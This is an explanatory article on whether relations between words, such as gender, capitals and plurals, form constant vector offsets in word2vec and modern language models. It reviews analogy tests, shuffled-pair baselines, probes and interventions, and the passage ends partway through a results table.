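# Word relations as vector offsets in language models

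## What does it mean to say that a relation between words is a vector?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It calculates with numbers, so each word enters it as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta that many experiments in this field use, the list has 4,096 entries. Training sets these numbers, and nobody decides beforehand what any one of them should stand for. Yet some relations between words appear as simple differences between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same list of numbers as subtracting "king" from "queen". The example became famous with word2vec, a 2013 program that learned one vector per word from plain text. It is less obvious whether the pattern carries over to modern language models, for which relations, and whether the models use it.

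Call the difference between the two vectors of a pair its offset. A relation is a set of ordered pairs (a, b), such as (man, woman), (king, queen) and (uncle, aunt). Write h(a) for the vector of word a. The claim is then that a single vector v satisfies

h(b) − h(a) ≈ v

for every pair in the set. Most of the trouble hides in h, because a language model has several vectors for the same word, and in ≈, because researchers have meant quite different degrees of agreement by it.

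### An example in three dimensions

Suppose that vectors had three entries instead of thousands, and take these invented values:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with king − man + woman |
|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 1, 0) | 0.38 |
| woman | (2, −1, 0) | 0.63 |
| king | (2.2, 0.9, 3) | 0.87 |
| queen | (2.1, −1.2, 2.8) | 0.999 |

Here the second entry separates male from female, and the third separates royalty from everyone else. Real vectors are not this simple. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that one could rotate a language model's internal vectors, along with the matrices that act on them, without changing its behaviour, so there is no particular reason for a single entry to mean anything.

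The offset from man to woman is (0, −2, 0), and the offset from king to queen is (−0.1, −2.1, −0.2). They differ, but not by much. Adding the man-to-woman offset to king gives king − man + woman = (2.2, −1.1, 3), and the remaining step is to look for the nearest word. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

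The dot product x · y multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and |x| is the length of x. For the computed vector and queen, the dot product is 2.2 × 2.1 + 1.1 × 1.2 + 3 × 2.8 = 14.34 and the lengths are 3.88 and 3.70, so the cosine is 0.999. King comes second at 0.87. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, but it does depend on the choice of coordinates, since stretching an axis changes the angles between vectors.

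If the two offsets were exactly equal, the four words would sit at the corners of a parallelogram. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) show this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*. Suppose that x₁ + r = y₁ and x₂ + r = y₂. Then y₁ − x₁ = y₂ − x₂, and rearranging gives x₂ − x₁ = y₂ − y₁. So if the gender offset is exactly the same for both pairs, the "royalty" offset is too, and king minus man equals queen minus woman. In the table, these differences are (0.2, −0.1, 3) and (0.1, −0.2, 2.8), so the four words form only an approximate parallelogram. Checking that opposite sides have equal lengths would not be enough, because in three or more dimensions four points can meet that condition without lying in one plane.

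The flat drawing makes the geometry look a little neater than it is. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves, even though the vectors for the two words in a pair point in fairly similar directions. A two-dimensional drawing cannot show both facts properly.

### A language model has several vectors for one word

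People use only one vector per word from word2vec, so the choice of h is clear there. Modern language models are transformers, neural networks that update their vectors many times between input and output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a running sum, which is easiest to follow for one word, say "king" in "They crowned the king".

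A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and many later models have more than 100,000. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) counted about 24,600 whole English words in the vocabulary of GPT-4's tokenizer, where "walk", "walks" and "walked" are separate tokens.

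If "king" is a single token, the model looks up its vector in the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token. This starting vector is the same in every text. It is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position in the text, to which each layer then adds two vectors.

The attention block comes first. It takes the vectors at this position and at all earlier ones, passes them through learned matrices, and adds a weighted mixture of the results to the stream. The weights depend on the vectors themselves. No other step moves information between positions, so it is through attention that the vector at "king" can come to reflect the word "crowned". The feedforward block then works on the one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function g, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the outcome.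 With x for the stream at one position, a layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + g(x′ W_in) W_out

apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. The value of the stream after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. As Elhage and colleagues stress, it is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything that the blocks have added so far. This is part of why offsets are interesting in a transformer at all: blocks act by addition, so if a relation is an offset, a block could in principle apply it in one step.

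After the last layer comes a second table, the unembedding table, with one vector u(y) for each token y that might follow. The model takes the dot product of the final hidden state h with each of these vectors to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token is y) = exp(h · u(y)) / (sum of exp(h · u(z)) over all tokens z)

"The vector for king" could be its entry in the embedding table or the unembedding table, or the hidden state at its position after any of the layers. The embedding table represents tokens as input and the unembedding table represents them as candidates for output, and an offset in one need not appear in the other. The hidden state has a different problem. By the end of the network it is used to score the next token, so it may have little to do with the word at its own position. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple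 Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, show this by asking GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland. The prompt ended in "A:", but when they scored the hidden state at that last position against the unembedding table, the top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19.

Hidden states also depend on the preceding text, so an experimenter has to hold that text fixed. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) put the same words in front of every item in a list given to Llama 2 7B. For cities and countries, the prefix was "She travelled to". They took the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer and tested whether Athens − Greece equals Beijing − China. A prefix can also clarify an ambiguous word such as "real", which few readers, and perhaps few models, would take for a currency without context.

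The last token matters because many words are split into several tokens. "Unhappiness", for example, may become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of "appiness" is the first where all the pieces are available. Researchers usually take the hidden state there as the vector for the whole word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *From Tokens to Words*. They took single-token words and split them artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In over 80% of cases, the hidden state at the last piece around layer 15, in the middle of Llama 2 7B, was closer to the intact word's entry in the embedding table than to any other entry. Words that normally have several tokens have no entry to compare with, so the researchers fed the last token's hidden state back into the model as if it were an input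 word, in a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. An offset experiment on long or rare words can therefore fail because the model has no good vector for the word, regardless of the relation being tested.

### How close do the offsets have to be?

Strictly, the claim is that v is the same vector for every pair. In a "linear analogy", as Ethayarajh and colleagues define it, a fixed vector r satisfies x + r = y exactly for every pair (x, y) in the relation. Every offset then has the same direction and length, and subtracting r from y always gives x. Researchers don't expect trained vectors to satisfy this definition exactly, but they can prove theorems about the ideal case.

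A weaker version requires the offsets to share a direction but lets their lengths vary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, adopt it for the unembedding table. Each offset must equal αv, where α can differ from pair to pair but must be positive, because a negative α would turn male-to-female into female-to-male. Two word pairs then form parallel lines but not necessarily a parallelogram, and *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) sorts the mathematical explanations of word analogies by which of these two shapes they predict. If only the direction is shared, the offset from "man" to "woman" gives the direction from "king" to "queen" but not the distance, so adding it to "king" can fall short of "queen" or overshoot it.

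Measured offsets do not meet even this standard exactly. Fournier and colleagues computed cosines between word2vec offsets within each of forty relations, with fifty word pairs per relation, and found them generally positive but small. The offsets within a relation therefore have a direction in common, but they also differ a great deal from pair to pair.

Weakest of all is the claim that the average offset is useful. Reif and colleagues compute it for word forms such as walk and walked:

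v = (1/n) × (sum of h(b) − h(a) over the n pairs)

This allows the individual offsets to vary widely around v, as long as adding v to "walk" gives something that works as "walked". But any list of word pairs has an average offset, and that average doesn't depend on which first word is paired with which second word, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In the three-dimensional example, the average of the two offsets is (−0.05, −2.05, −0.1). If we mismatch the pairs as man–queen and king–woman, the offsets become (0.1, −2.2, 2.8) and (−0.2, −1.9, −3). Their cosine is −0.33, compared with 0.99 for the correct pairs, but their average is the same.

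This matters for a relation like country to capital. If country names occupy one region of the space and city names another, every country-to-city offset will point roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. Parallel offsets may therefore show only that the model distinguishes countries from capitals, which Fournier and colleagues separate from encoding the relation *capital of*. We can say the model encodes the relation only if the offsets between correct pairs line up better than those between mismatched pairs.

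### Adding a vector and reading one out

Training a linear probe is another way to find a vector for gender, and people easily confuse that vector with an offset. The probe is a list of weights w, fitted to labelled examples, that turns a hidden state h into a score w · h. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the word as female.

In the example, the weights (3, −1, 0) give man 5, king 5.7, woman 7 and queen 7.5, so a probe with a threshold of 6.5 sorts all four words correctly. But these weights work poorly as an offset, because they point about 72 degrees away from the man-to-woman offset. Scaled to that offset's length and added to king, they give about (4.1, 0.3, 3), which is closer to king (cosine 0.94) than to queen (0.89). Many different weights can put the words on the correct sides of the threshold, but an offset added to king has to produce a vector close to queen.

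Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a more formal reason for distinguishing offsets from probes. Doubling the second entry of every vector changes the man-to-woman offset from (0, −2, 0) to (0, −4, 0), but a probe with weights (0, −1, 0) must change to (0, −0.5, 0) to give the same scores. In general, when an invertible matrix A transforms the vectors, an offset v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w. It is easy to treat offsets and probes as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

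A probe can also learn correlations that have nothing to do with the relation. Park and colleagues give the example of a training text whose French passages are disproportionately about men. A gender probe could then use whether the text is French as part of its evidence. The offset between matched words such as king and queen avoids this problem because both words are in the same language.

An offset does work as a readout in one place, the unembedding table. The formula for next-token probabilities implies that the logarithm of P(queen)/P(king) equals h · (u(queen) − u(king)), so the offset between the two words' entries measures how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king" for any final hidden state h. To push the model towards "queen", one would add a vector from the space of hidden states to h, and that vector need not have the same components as u(queen) − u(king).

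The idea that word relations are vectors is part of the broader linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their vector spaces. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, while the weak form covers only some. Many of these features don't involve word pairs. For example, researchers found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge, but there is no second word from which to subtract "Golden Gate Bridge". This evidence supports the general hypothesis but doesn't show that plurals or capitals are constant offsets.

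A relation may still be linear even if a constant offset fails to capture it. It may fit the more general form h(b) ≈ W h(a) + c, where W is a matrix and c is a constant vector. A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged, so h(b) ≈ h(a) + c.

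## How is a relation vector tested, and what did the early analogy tests get wrong?

In 1973, forty years before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed concepts as points in a space of a few dimensions and solved analogies by completing a parallelogram. The answer to "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" should lie near pig − rat + goat. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the positions came from multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. In 2013 researchers began to take the positions from plain text instead and test the arithmetic on thousands of questions at a time.

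### The 2013 tests

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, used a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model that reads a text one word at a time. They trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news and took one vector per word from its input table. Their questions had the form "a is to b as c is to what?", for example "see is to saw as return is to what?". To answer one, they scaled all the vectors to length 1, computed b − a + c, and chose the word x with the largest

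cos(x, b − a + c)

The 8,000 questions covered plurals, possessives, comparatives and verb forms. The best vectors, which combined several networks, gave the expected word d for 39.6% of them (62.2% for verbs and 23.9% for adjectives). A random guess would almost never be right, because the vocabulary had 82,000 words. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, reached 16.5% at most.

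Later the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which needs much less computation to train because it removes the network's hidden layer. One version predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. The paper also introduced a larger test, now usually called the Google set, with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and 10,675 about grammar. Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 entries, trained on six billion words of news, reached 65.6% accuracy. The older recurrent vectors reached 24.6%, but were trained on far less text. All these figures use the offset of a single example pair. Averaging the offsets of ten pairs raised the accuracy of the best vectors by about ten points.

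### Adding similarities or multiplying them

The score cos(x, b − a + c) seems to measure offsets, but one can rewrite it without any. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, point out that the dot product x · (b − a + c) splits into three parts, and that the length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate x. For vectors of length 1, the rule therefore picks the word with the largest

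cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

For king − man + woman, this is a word that resembles "woman" and "king" but not "man". The trouble with such a sum is that one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", with these similarities from vectors of word counts:

| Candidate | To England (b) | To London (a) | To Baghdad (c) | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
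|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

The additive rule answers Mosul, another Iraqi city, because closeness to Baghdad swamps the much smaller sign that the answer should be a country. Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule maximises

cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

where the small constant prevents division by zero. Now ratios matter. Iraq is 1.6 times as similar to England as Mosul is, and that is enough for it to win.

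The multiplicative rule doesn't work with negative cosines, so for word2vec Levy and Goldberg first convert each cosine s to (s + 1)/2. This brings the ratios closer to 1 and undoes some of the rule's benefit. They report that Iraq also scores higher than Mosul with word2vec vectors, 0.736 to 0.691, but those scores come from the unconverted cosines. After the conversion, Mosul would again score higher, 0.87 to 0.83.

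The multiplicative rule still raised accuracy over the whole Google set, from 62.7% to 66.7% for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the count vectors. The count vectors don't come from a neural network. Each entry records how strongly a word is associated with one particular neighbouring word. So the regularity is already present in which words occur together, and explanations of why offsets arise start from that fact.

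Levy and Goldberg also tried the rule closest to the claim about parallel offsets, which picks the x with the largest cos(x − c, b − a). This rule uses only the direction from c to x. It got 14.5% right on the Google set with the skip-gram vectors. Many of the nearly 190,000 words lie in the female direction from "king", and most of them are not royal.

The direction-only rule did better than the additive rule (44.8% against 38.5%) on a different test, SemEval-2012, which only requires ranking word pairs from a given list. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had also reported good results on SemEval. Their paper describes using the additive rule there, but they told Levy and Goldberg that they had used the direction-only rule. The additive rule scored well on open questions partly because it tends to pick words close to c, and the criticism began with this tendency.

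### The nearest word is usually one of the inputs

In describing the scoring rule, Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they discard the question's own words from the search. So when the question contains "man", "woman" and "king", none of these can be the answer. To see why this matters, take another set of invented vectors:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with king − man + woman |
|---|---|---|
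| man | (2, 0.2, 0) | 0.582 |
| woman | (2, −0.2, 0) | 0.593 |
| king | (2.2, 0.2, 3) | 0.994 |
| queen | (2.6, −0.2, 2.6) | 0.988 |

The computed vector is (2.2, −0.2, 3), and the nearest word is king. The test returns queen only if we exclude king from the candidates. We would also get queen by skipping the arithmetic and picking the other word closest to king, because the cosine between them is 0.983, far above king's cosine with man or woman. A correct answer here is therefore almost no evidence that the two gender offsets agree.

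Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that with skip-gram vectors and no words excluded, the nearest word to b − a + c was c in 93% of the questions and b in another 5%. Fournier and colleagues found the same pattern on BATS, a broader set of questions. Word2vec's accuracy on grammatical forms was 68.6% with the input words excluded and 9.9% with them allowed.

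One might guess that the offsets are simply too short to move the vector away from c. But the offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors, so Fournier and colleagues looked for the reason in their directions. Their argument is simplest for word vectors of length 1. Write o for the offset b − a. The vector c + o is closer to d than to c if

o · (d − c) > 1 − c · d

The right-hand side equals half the squared distance from c to d, so the offset b − a must move c more than halfway to d, measured along the line between them. If the offsets b − a and d − c are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. In word2vec, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation is only about 0.3 for grammatical forms and lower for all other relations. In the table above, the king-to-queen offset has length 0.69, and the man-to-woman offset covers only 0.23 of it.

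Linzen objects that the rule excluding the input words is part of the solver, so we can't infer from the solver's success how the vectors are arranged. The rule is not unreasonable in itself, since a person answering "man is to woman as king is to what?" wouldn't say "king" either. But it can also rule out correct answers. If a question about nationality involves two Americans, the right answer is one of the excluded words. This is probably why word2vec's accuracy on factual relations rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%, when Fournier and colleagues allowed the input words.

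Linzen proposed simple baselines, one of which ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. For plurals, it was right 70% of the time. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time, because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that moving the wrong way doesn't matter much. The baselines did badly on superlatives, so the offset's success there is better evidence that it captures the relation.

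He also reversed the questions. If "debug" to "debugging" is a constant offset, then so is "debugging" to "debug", and accuracy should be the same in both directions. It fell by 11 points on average. Accuracy was 69% from a US city to its state, but 17% from the state to the city. Since many cities share a state, their offsets cannot all be equal, which may explain that case. It can't explain capitals, where accuracy fell from 90% (Athens to Greece) to 53% (Greece to Athens). Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline at 0.72. Much of the score therefore depended on how crowded the space is around the answer.

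Accounting for these baselines can reverse a comparison between sets of vectors. Linzen trained three versions of word2vec that differed in how many neighbouring words counted as context. The version with the narrowest context had the lowest accuracy, at 53% compared with 58% and 60% for the others. But it had the largest lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline, so it gave the best evidence of consistent offsets.

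### A broader set of relations

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, extended this criticism to two other methods of solving analogies, which perform better but also depend on how similar the words are. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), both they and Linzen found that accuracy falls as the words in a question get further apart. Analogy tests therefore work best for relations like that between banana and bananas, where the words are already close.

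The choice of relations had made the problem hard to see. In the Google set, two of the fourteen relations are about capitals, and they supply 57% of all the questions about meaning. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has forty relations with fifty word pairs each, in four equal groups:

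- inflection, or grammatical forms of a word (student, students)
- derivation, or new words made from old ones (life, lifeless)
- encyclopedic facts (Athens, Greece; dog, bark)
- lexicographic relations such as synonyms, opposites and parts (sofa, couch; up, down; car, engine)

They tested BATS with GloVe, a 2014 program that learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. GloVe had held the record on the Google set, and their own copy scored even higher there, at 80.4%. The same kind of vectors, built with the same settings, averaged 28.5% on BATS, even though BATS accepts several correct answers where they exist, such as both "mammal" and "canine" for what a dog is. Inflection was the easiest group. Derivation was surprisingly hard, and only three of its ten relations reached 20%.

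One typical error came from a second set of vectors, built from word counts. Given "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the answer was "potatoes" instead of "brown". The test excluded the three input words, so the result was just the next closest word to "potato".

Vectors can encode a relation and still score low on BATS. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) instead scored each candidate by combining its similarity to c with an estimate of how well it fits the class of expected answers. For a question about colours, that class is colour words. This improved accuracy by up to 30% for some vectors and relations, so the vectors held information that adding an offset did not retrieve. Because the analogy test can either overstate or understate what vectors encode, later researchers have turned to tests that measure one thing at a time.

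### Do the individual offsets agree?

If a relation has one vector, the offsets of its word pairs should point the same way. One test is to average the cosines between every two offsets. This average needs a baseline, because country-to-capital offsets, for example, can point in similar directions just from countries and capitals lying in different regions of the space.

Fournier and colleagues get the baseline by shuffling. They keep the first word of every pair and hand out the second words at random, so that France may go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. They then compare the cosines among the correct offsets with those among the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine picked at random from the correct pairs is higher than one picked at random from the shuffled pairs, averaged over fifty shuffles. A score of 1 means that the two groups don't overlap,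 and 0.5 is chance. For word2vec on BATS they found:

| Relations | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For grammatical forms, the correct offsets agree far better than the shuffled ones. This is the strongest evidence from the word2vec period that some relations are approximate offsets, and none of Linzen's objections apply to it because the test doesn't search for a nearest word. Offsets for encyclopedic relations agree more than those for derivation, but nearly all of that agreement remains after shuffling. Fournier and colleagues even found a higher average, 0.260, when they paired the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another.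 The average fell to zero only when both words of each pair were random.

The shuffled test also ranks sets of vectors differently from the analogy test. Numberbatch, which adds knowledge from a hand-built database to vectors learned from text, gets 36.0% on the inflection analogies, about half of word2vec's score. But its pairing consistency is 0.924, the best of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared.

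Shuffling also has a limit. A result above chance in this permutation test shows that the correct pairing matters, but not that it matters much. A pairing consistency of 0.559 is above the chance level of 0.5, but few people would conclude from it that *capital of* is a constant vector.

### What an average offset can and cannot show

Many experiments reduce a relation to its average offset. For countries and capitals, this is the average capital vector minus the average country vector, so it stays the same even if the capitals are shuffled so that every country has the wrong one. Likewise, the mismatched pairs man–queen and king–woman have the same average offset as man–woman and king–queen. The average therefore cannot show whether the offset is consistent from pair to pair.

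It is also misleading to report how well the individual offsets line up with their own average, because each of them is part of it. Fournier and colleagues work out the size of this effect. For n offsets scaled to length 1, with an average pairwise cosine of m, the average cosine with the mean direction is

√(1/n + m × (n − 1)/n)

This score is already 0.14 for fifty pairs that have nothing in common (m = 0), and 0.45 for five such pairs. A relation with fifty pairs and an average pairwise cosine of 0.30 would score 0.56, which looks much more like a constant offset even though both numbers describe the same vectors.

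### Predicting pairs that played no part in the average

A fairer use of the average is to predict the second word of a pair from the first. One computes the relation vector v from other pairs, adds it to the first word's vector, and checks whether the nearest word is the second. The test pair must be excluded because, in an average over n pairs, its own offset would contribute 1/n of v, giving it part of the answer.

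To test a relation vector, we have to hold out word pairs rather than individual questions. The Google set combines each pair with every other pair in its relation, so its 506 gender questions come from only 23 pairs (23 × 22 = 506). If we held out a random half of the questions, almost every word in them would also appear in the other half.

A relation vector v can succeed on held-out pairs without encoding which capital belongs to which country. Suppose that France + v is nearest to Paris. The score of a candidate x is the sum of x · h(France) and x · v. If v is just the difference between typical capitals and typical countries, x · v is about the same for every capital. It raises all capitals above other words, and Paris then ranks first among them because it is similar to France. The natural baseline is therefore to rank only the capitals by their closeness to France, without v. If this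 works equally well, v has contributed only the class of the answer.

Levy and Goldberg noted that if France and Paris differ mainly along one shared *capital of* direction, they should be similar in other respects, so their closeness is not itself a flaw. The constant-offset claim requires that the two words in each pair be close apart from v, and that v be the same for every pair. The baseline shows how much of the success comes from the first condition alone.

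### Probes and control tasks

Researchers often train a linear probe on hidden states to detect a property such as "female". High accuracy suggests that the property is easy to read from those states, but it may also mean that the probe learned the answers during its own training.

A probe can memorise the labels of individual words when the space has thousands of dimensions. In a d-dimensional space, a linear classifier can split d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points are specially arranged. A probe on Llama 2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, could therefore fit arbitrary labels for 4,000 words. Testing on other sentences doesn't fully solve this, because the same words occur again in them. The probe may have memorised that "queen" is female without finding any direction that female words share.

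Lee and colleagues trace the usual remedy to Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks in 2019. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, and the experimenter trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The hidden states cannot contain a random label in any systematic way, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe reaches 95% on gender, that is weak evidence that the hidden states encode gender if it also reaches 90% on random labels, and much stronger evidence if it reaches only 60% on them.

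Other researchers measure how much data a probe needs before it works well, since a property that takes ten thousand examples to find is less accessible than one that takes fifty. A linear probe's failure also doesn't prove that information is absent, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly. White and colleagues, for example, recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

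Even a perfect gender probe doesn't show that the word pairs share an offset, because each pair could cross the probe's boundary in a different direction. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether the model uses a vector, one has to intervene: change a hidden state while the model runs and see what happens to the output. In the simplest version, the experimenter adds a multiple of v,

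h′ = h + αv

and checks whether the model now gives "queen" a higher probability than "king".

It is important to look at the model's output and not at a probe. Suppose that we measure gender by the dot product h · v. After the intervention it equals

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α|v|²

The measured gender goes up by α|v|² for any vector v in any network, even one whose output doesn't depend on v. Lee and colleagues use this identity to connect definitions of linear representation based on adding vectors with those based on reading them out. But the identity is just algebra, so it can't be evidence about a model.

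A change in the output is evidence, but it too needs controls. Adding any large enough vector will disturb a model, so the test should compare v with random vectors of the same length. It should also check that outputs unrelated to the relation stay the same. A vector that turns "king" into "queen" but also turns English into French represents more than gender. The average offset still carries no information about which words were paired. When adding a country-to-capital vector makes a model name the right capital, the vector may only cause the later layers to produce a capital, while the rest of the hidden state determines which one.

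Experimenters can also remove a direction, as in the work on gender directions, or swap in its value from another text. Geiger and colleagues developed a swapping method that rotates the hidden state, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with those from a run on a different prompt, and rotates the result back. If the chosen coordinates encode gender, swapping in those from a sentence about a queen should change only the gender of the output. The swapped values also come from the model's ordinary operation, whereas h + αv may be a state that no real text produces, especially when α is large.

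### Saying exactly what one has tested

Because there are so many tests, "gender is linear in language models" could mean many different things. Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, is hardly a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is only that *some* features are directions, finding a feature that isn't one doesn't refute it. They want each claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the dataset.

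All four can change the result. The dataset mattered for the GloVe vectors, which did well or badly depending on the questions. To show that the choice of feature matters, Lee and colleagues use Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. A linear probe that had to tell black pieces from white ones using the model's hidden states was right only 62–75% of the time. When the probe had to tell the player's own pieces from the opponent's instead, it reached 99% at the fourth layer. Whether the same information about the board looks linear therefore depends on how the feature is described.

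The layer matters because the mathematical arguments for linear structure, by Park and colleagues and others, apply to the final hidden state, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained why. A theorem about the last layer does not guarantee that a probe at layer 15 will find the same structure. Results for one model may not carry over to another either.

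Lee and colleagues also distinguish the claim that information is present in the hidden state from the claim that the model uses it, which researchers often treat as one. For presence, they define a feature as linearly represented if some matrix W and constant c make W h + c match it, with an average error over the dataset below a stated tolerance. The model uses the information if a specified change to the hidden state causes the corresponding change in the output. Analogy tests, shuffled pairs, held-out pairs and probes help test whether the information is present, but only interventions test whether the model uses it.

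The definition of presence allows any matrix W, so it is broader than the claim that a relation is a constant offset. A relation can therefore pass Lee and colleagues' test without having a relation vector. For word relations, their list of four items needs at least a fifth, which specifies the form the linear map may take.

Yao and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that offsets and probes respond differently to a change of coordinates. They prove that, as a result, no general method of converting a probe into an offset works in all coordinate systems. The conversion requires first choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Yet researchers regularly compute the cosine between a probe and an offset, or add a probe's weights to a hidden state. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, did both. This isn't necessarily wrong, but the result depends on the choice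 of inner product, which papers rarely mention.

Whether two offsets are equal doesn't depend on the coordinates, but their cosines and lengths do. If h(b) − h(a) = h(d) − h(c), the equation still holds after multiplying all four vectors by any invertible matrix. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. Lengths change with scale, so "we added the vector with strength 5" has no fixed meaning across layers or models unless one also reports how long the hidden states are.

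In some parts of a transformer, cosines don't describe the model's behaviour. An attention block compares positions by taking dot products between query and key vectors. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, and therefore the model's output too, but it can greatly change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that such cosines are properties of a particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so the angles between offsets are safer to measure there.

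But even there the choice of inner product matters, as the invented king and queen vectors show. Multiplying the second entry of all four vectors by five neither adds nor removes information, but it changes the result of king − man + woman to (2.2, −1, 3). The cosine of this result with queen is still 0.989, but its cosine with king has dropped from 0.994 to 0.865, so queen now ranks above king without excluding the input words.

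## Are plurals and tenses constant offsets in a model's vocabulary?

Inflection had the most consistent offsets in word2vec, so plurals and tenses are a natural first place to look for relation vectors in a modern language model. The embedding table is the part of the model most like word2vec, since it holds one fixed vector per token. Reif and colleagues tested the table for such offsets because they wanted to save space. If "walked" is "walk" plus a past-tense vector, it doesn't need its own entry. Merging capitalised, inflected and derived forms with their base words would cut the number of English words in GPT-4's vocabulary by 42%, to 14,300.

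### Composing a word and reading it back

Reif and colleagues take their word pairs from UniMorph, a database of word forms in many languages. For the past tense, they collect every pair of a base word b and its past form w that differ only in tense and both have a token in the model's vocabulary. The past-tense vector v_past is the average offset e(w) − e(b) over these pairs, where e(w) is the entry for w in the embedding table. They then replace e(walked) with e(walk) + v_past. For a word that differs from its base in two ways, such as "Walked", they add two vectors. They compute a separate set of vectors for the unembedding table in the same way.

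To find out how the model interprets a composed vector, they use Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), which puts the vector into a prompt in place of a word and lets the model continue the text. Here the prompt contains the vector four times, with a comma after each. If the model interprets the vector as "walked", it should continue the list with "walked".

The "embedding" score counts how often this works when the composed vector goes straight into the prompt. For the "early layers" score, the researchers first run the composed vector through the model on its own, with no other text. They take the hidden states from the first ten layers, put each into the prompt, and count a success if at least one of them produces the right word. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, gave these results:

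| Form | Words with a token | Embedding | Early layers | Words without a token | Embedding | Early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 800 | 92% | 96% | 3,400 | 30% | 56% |
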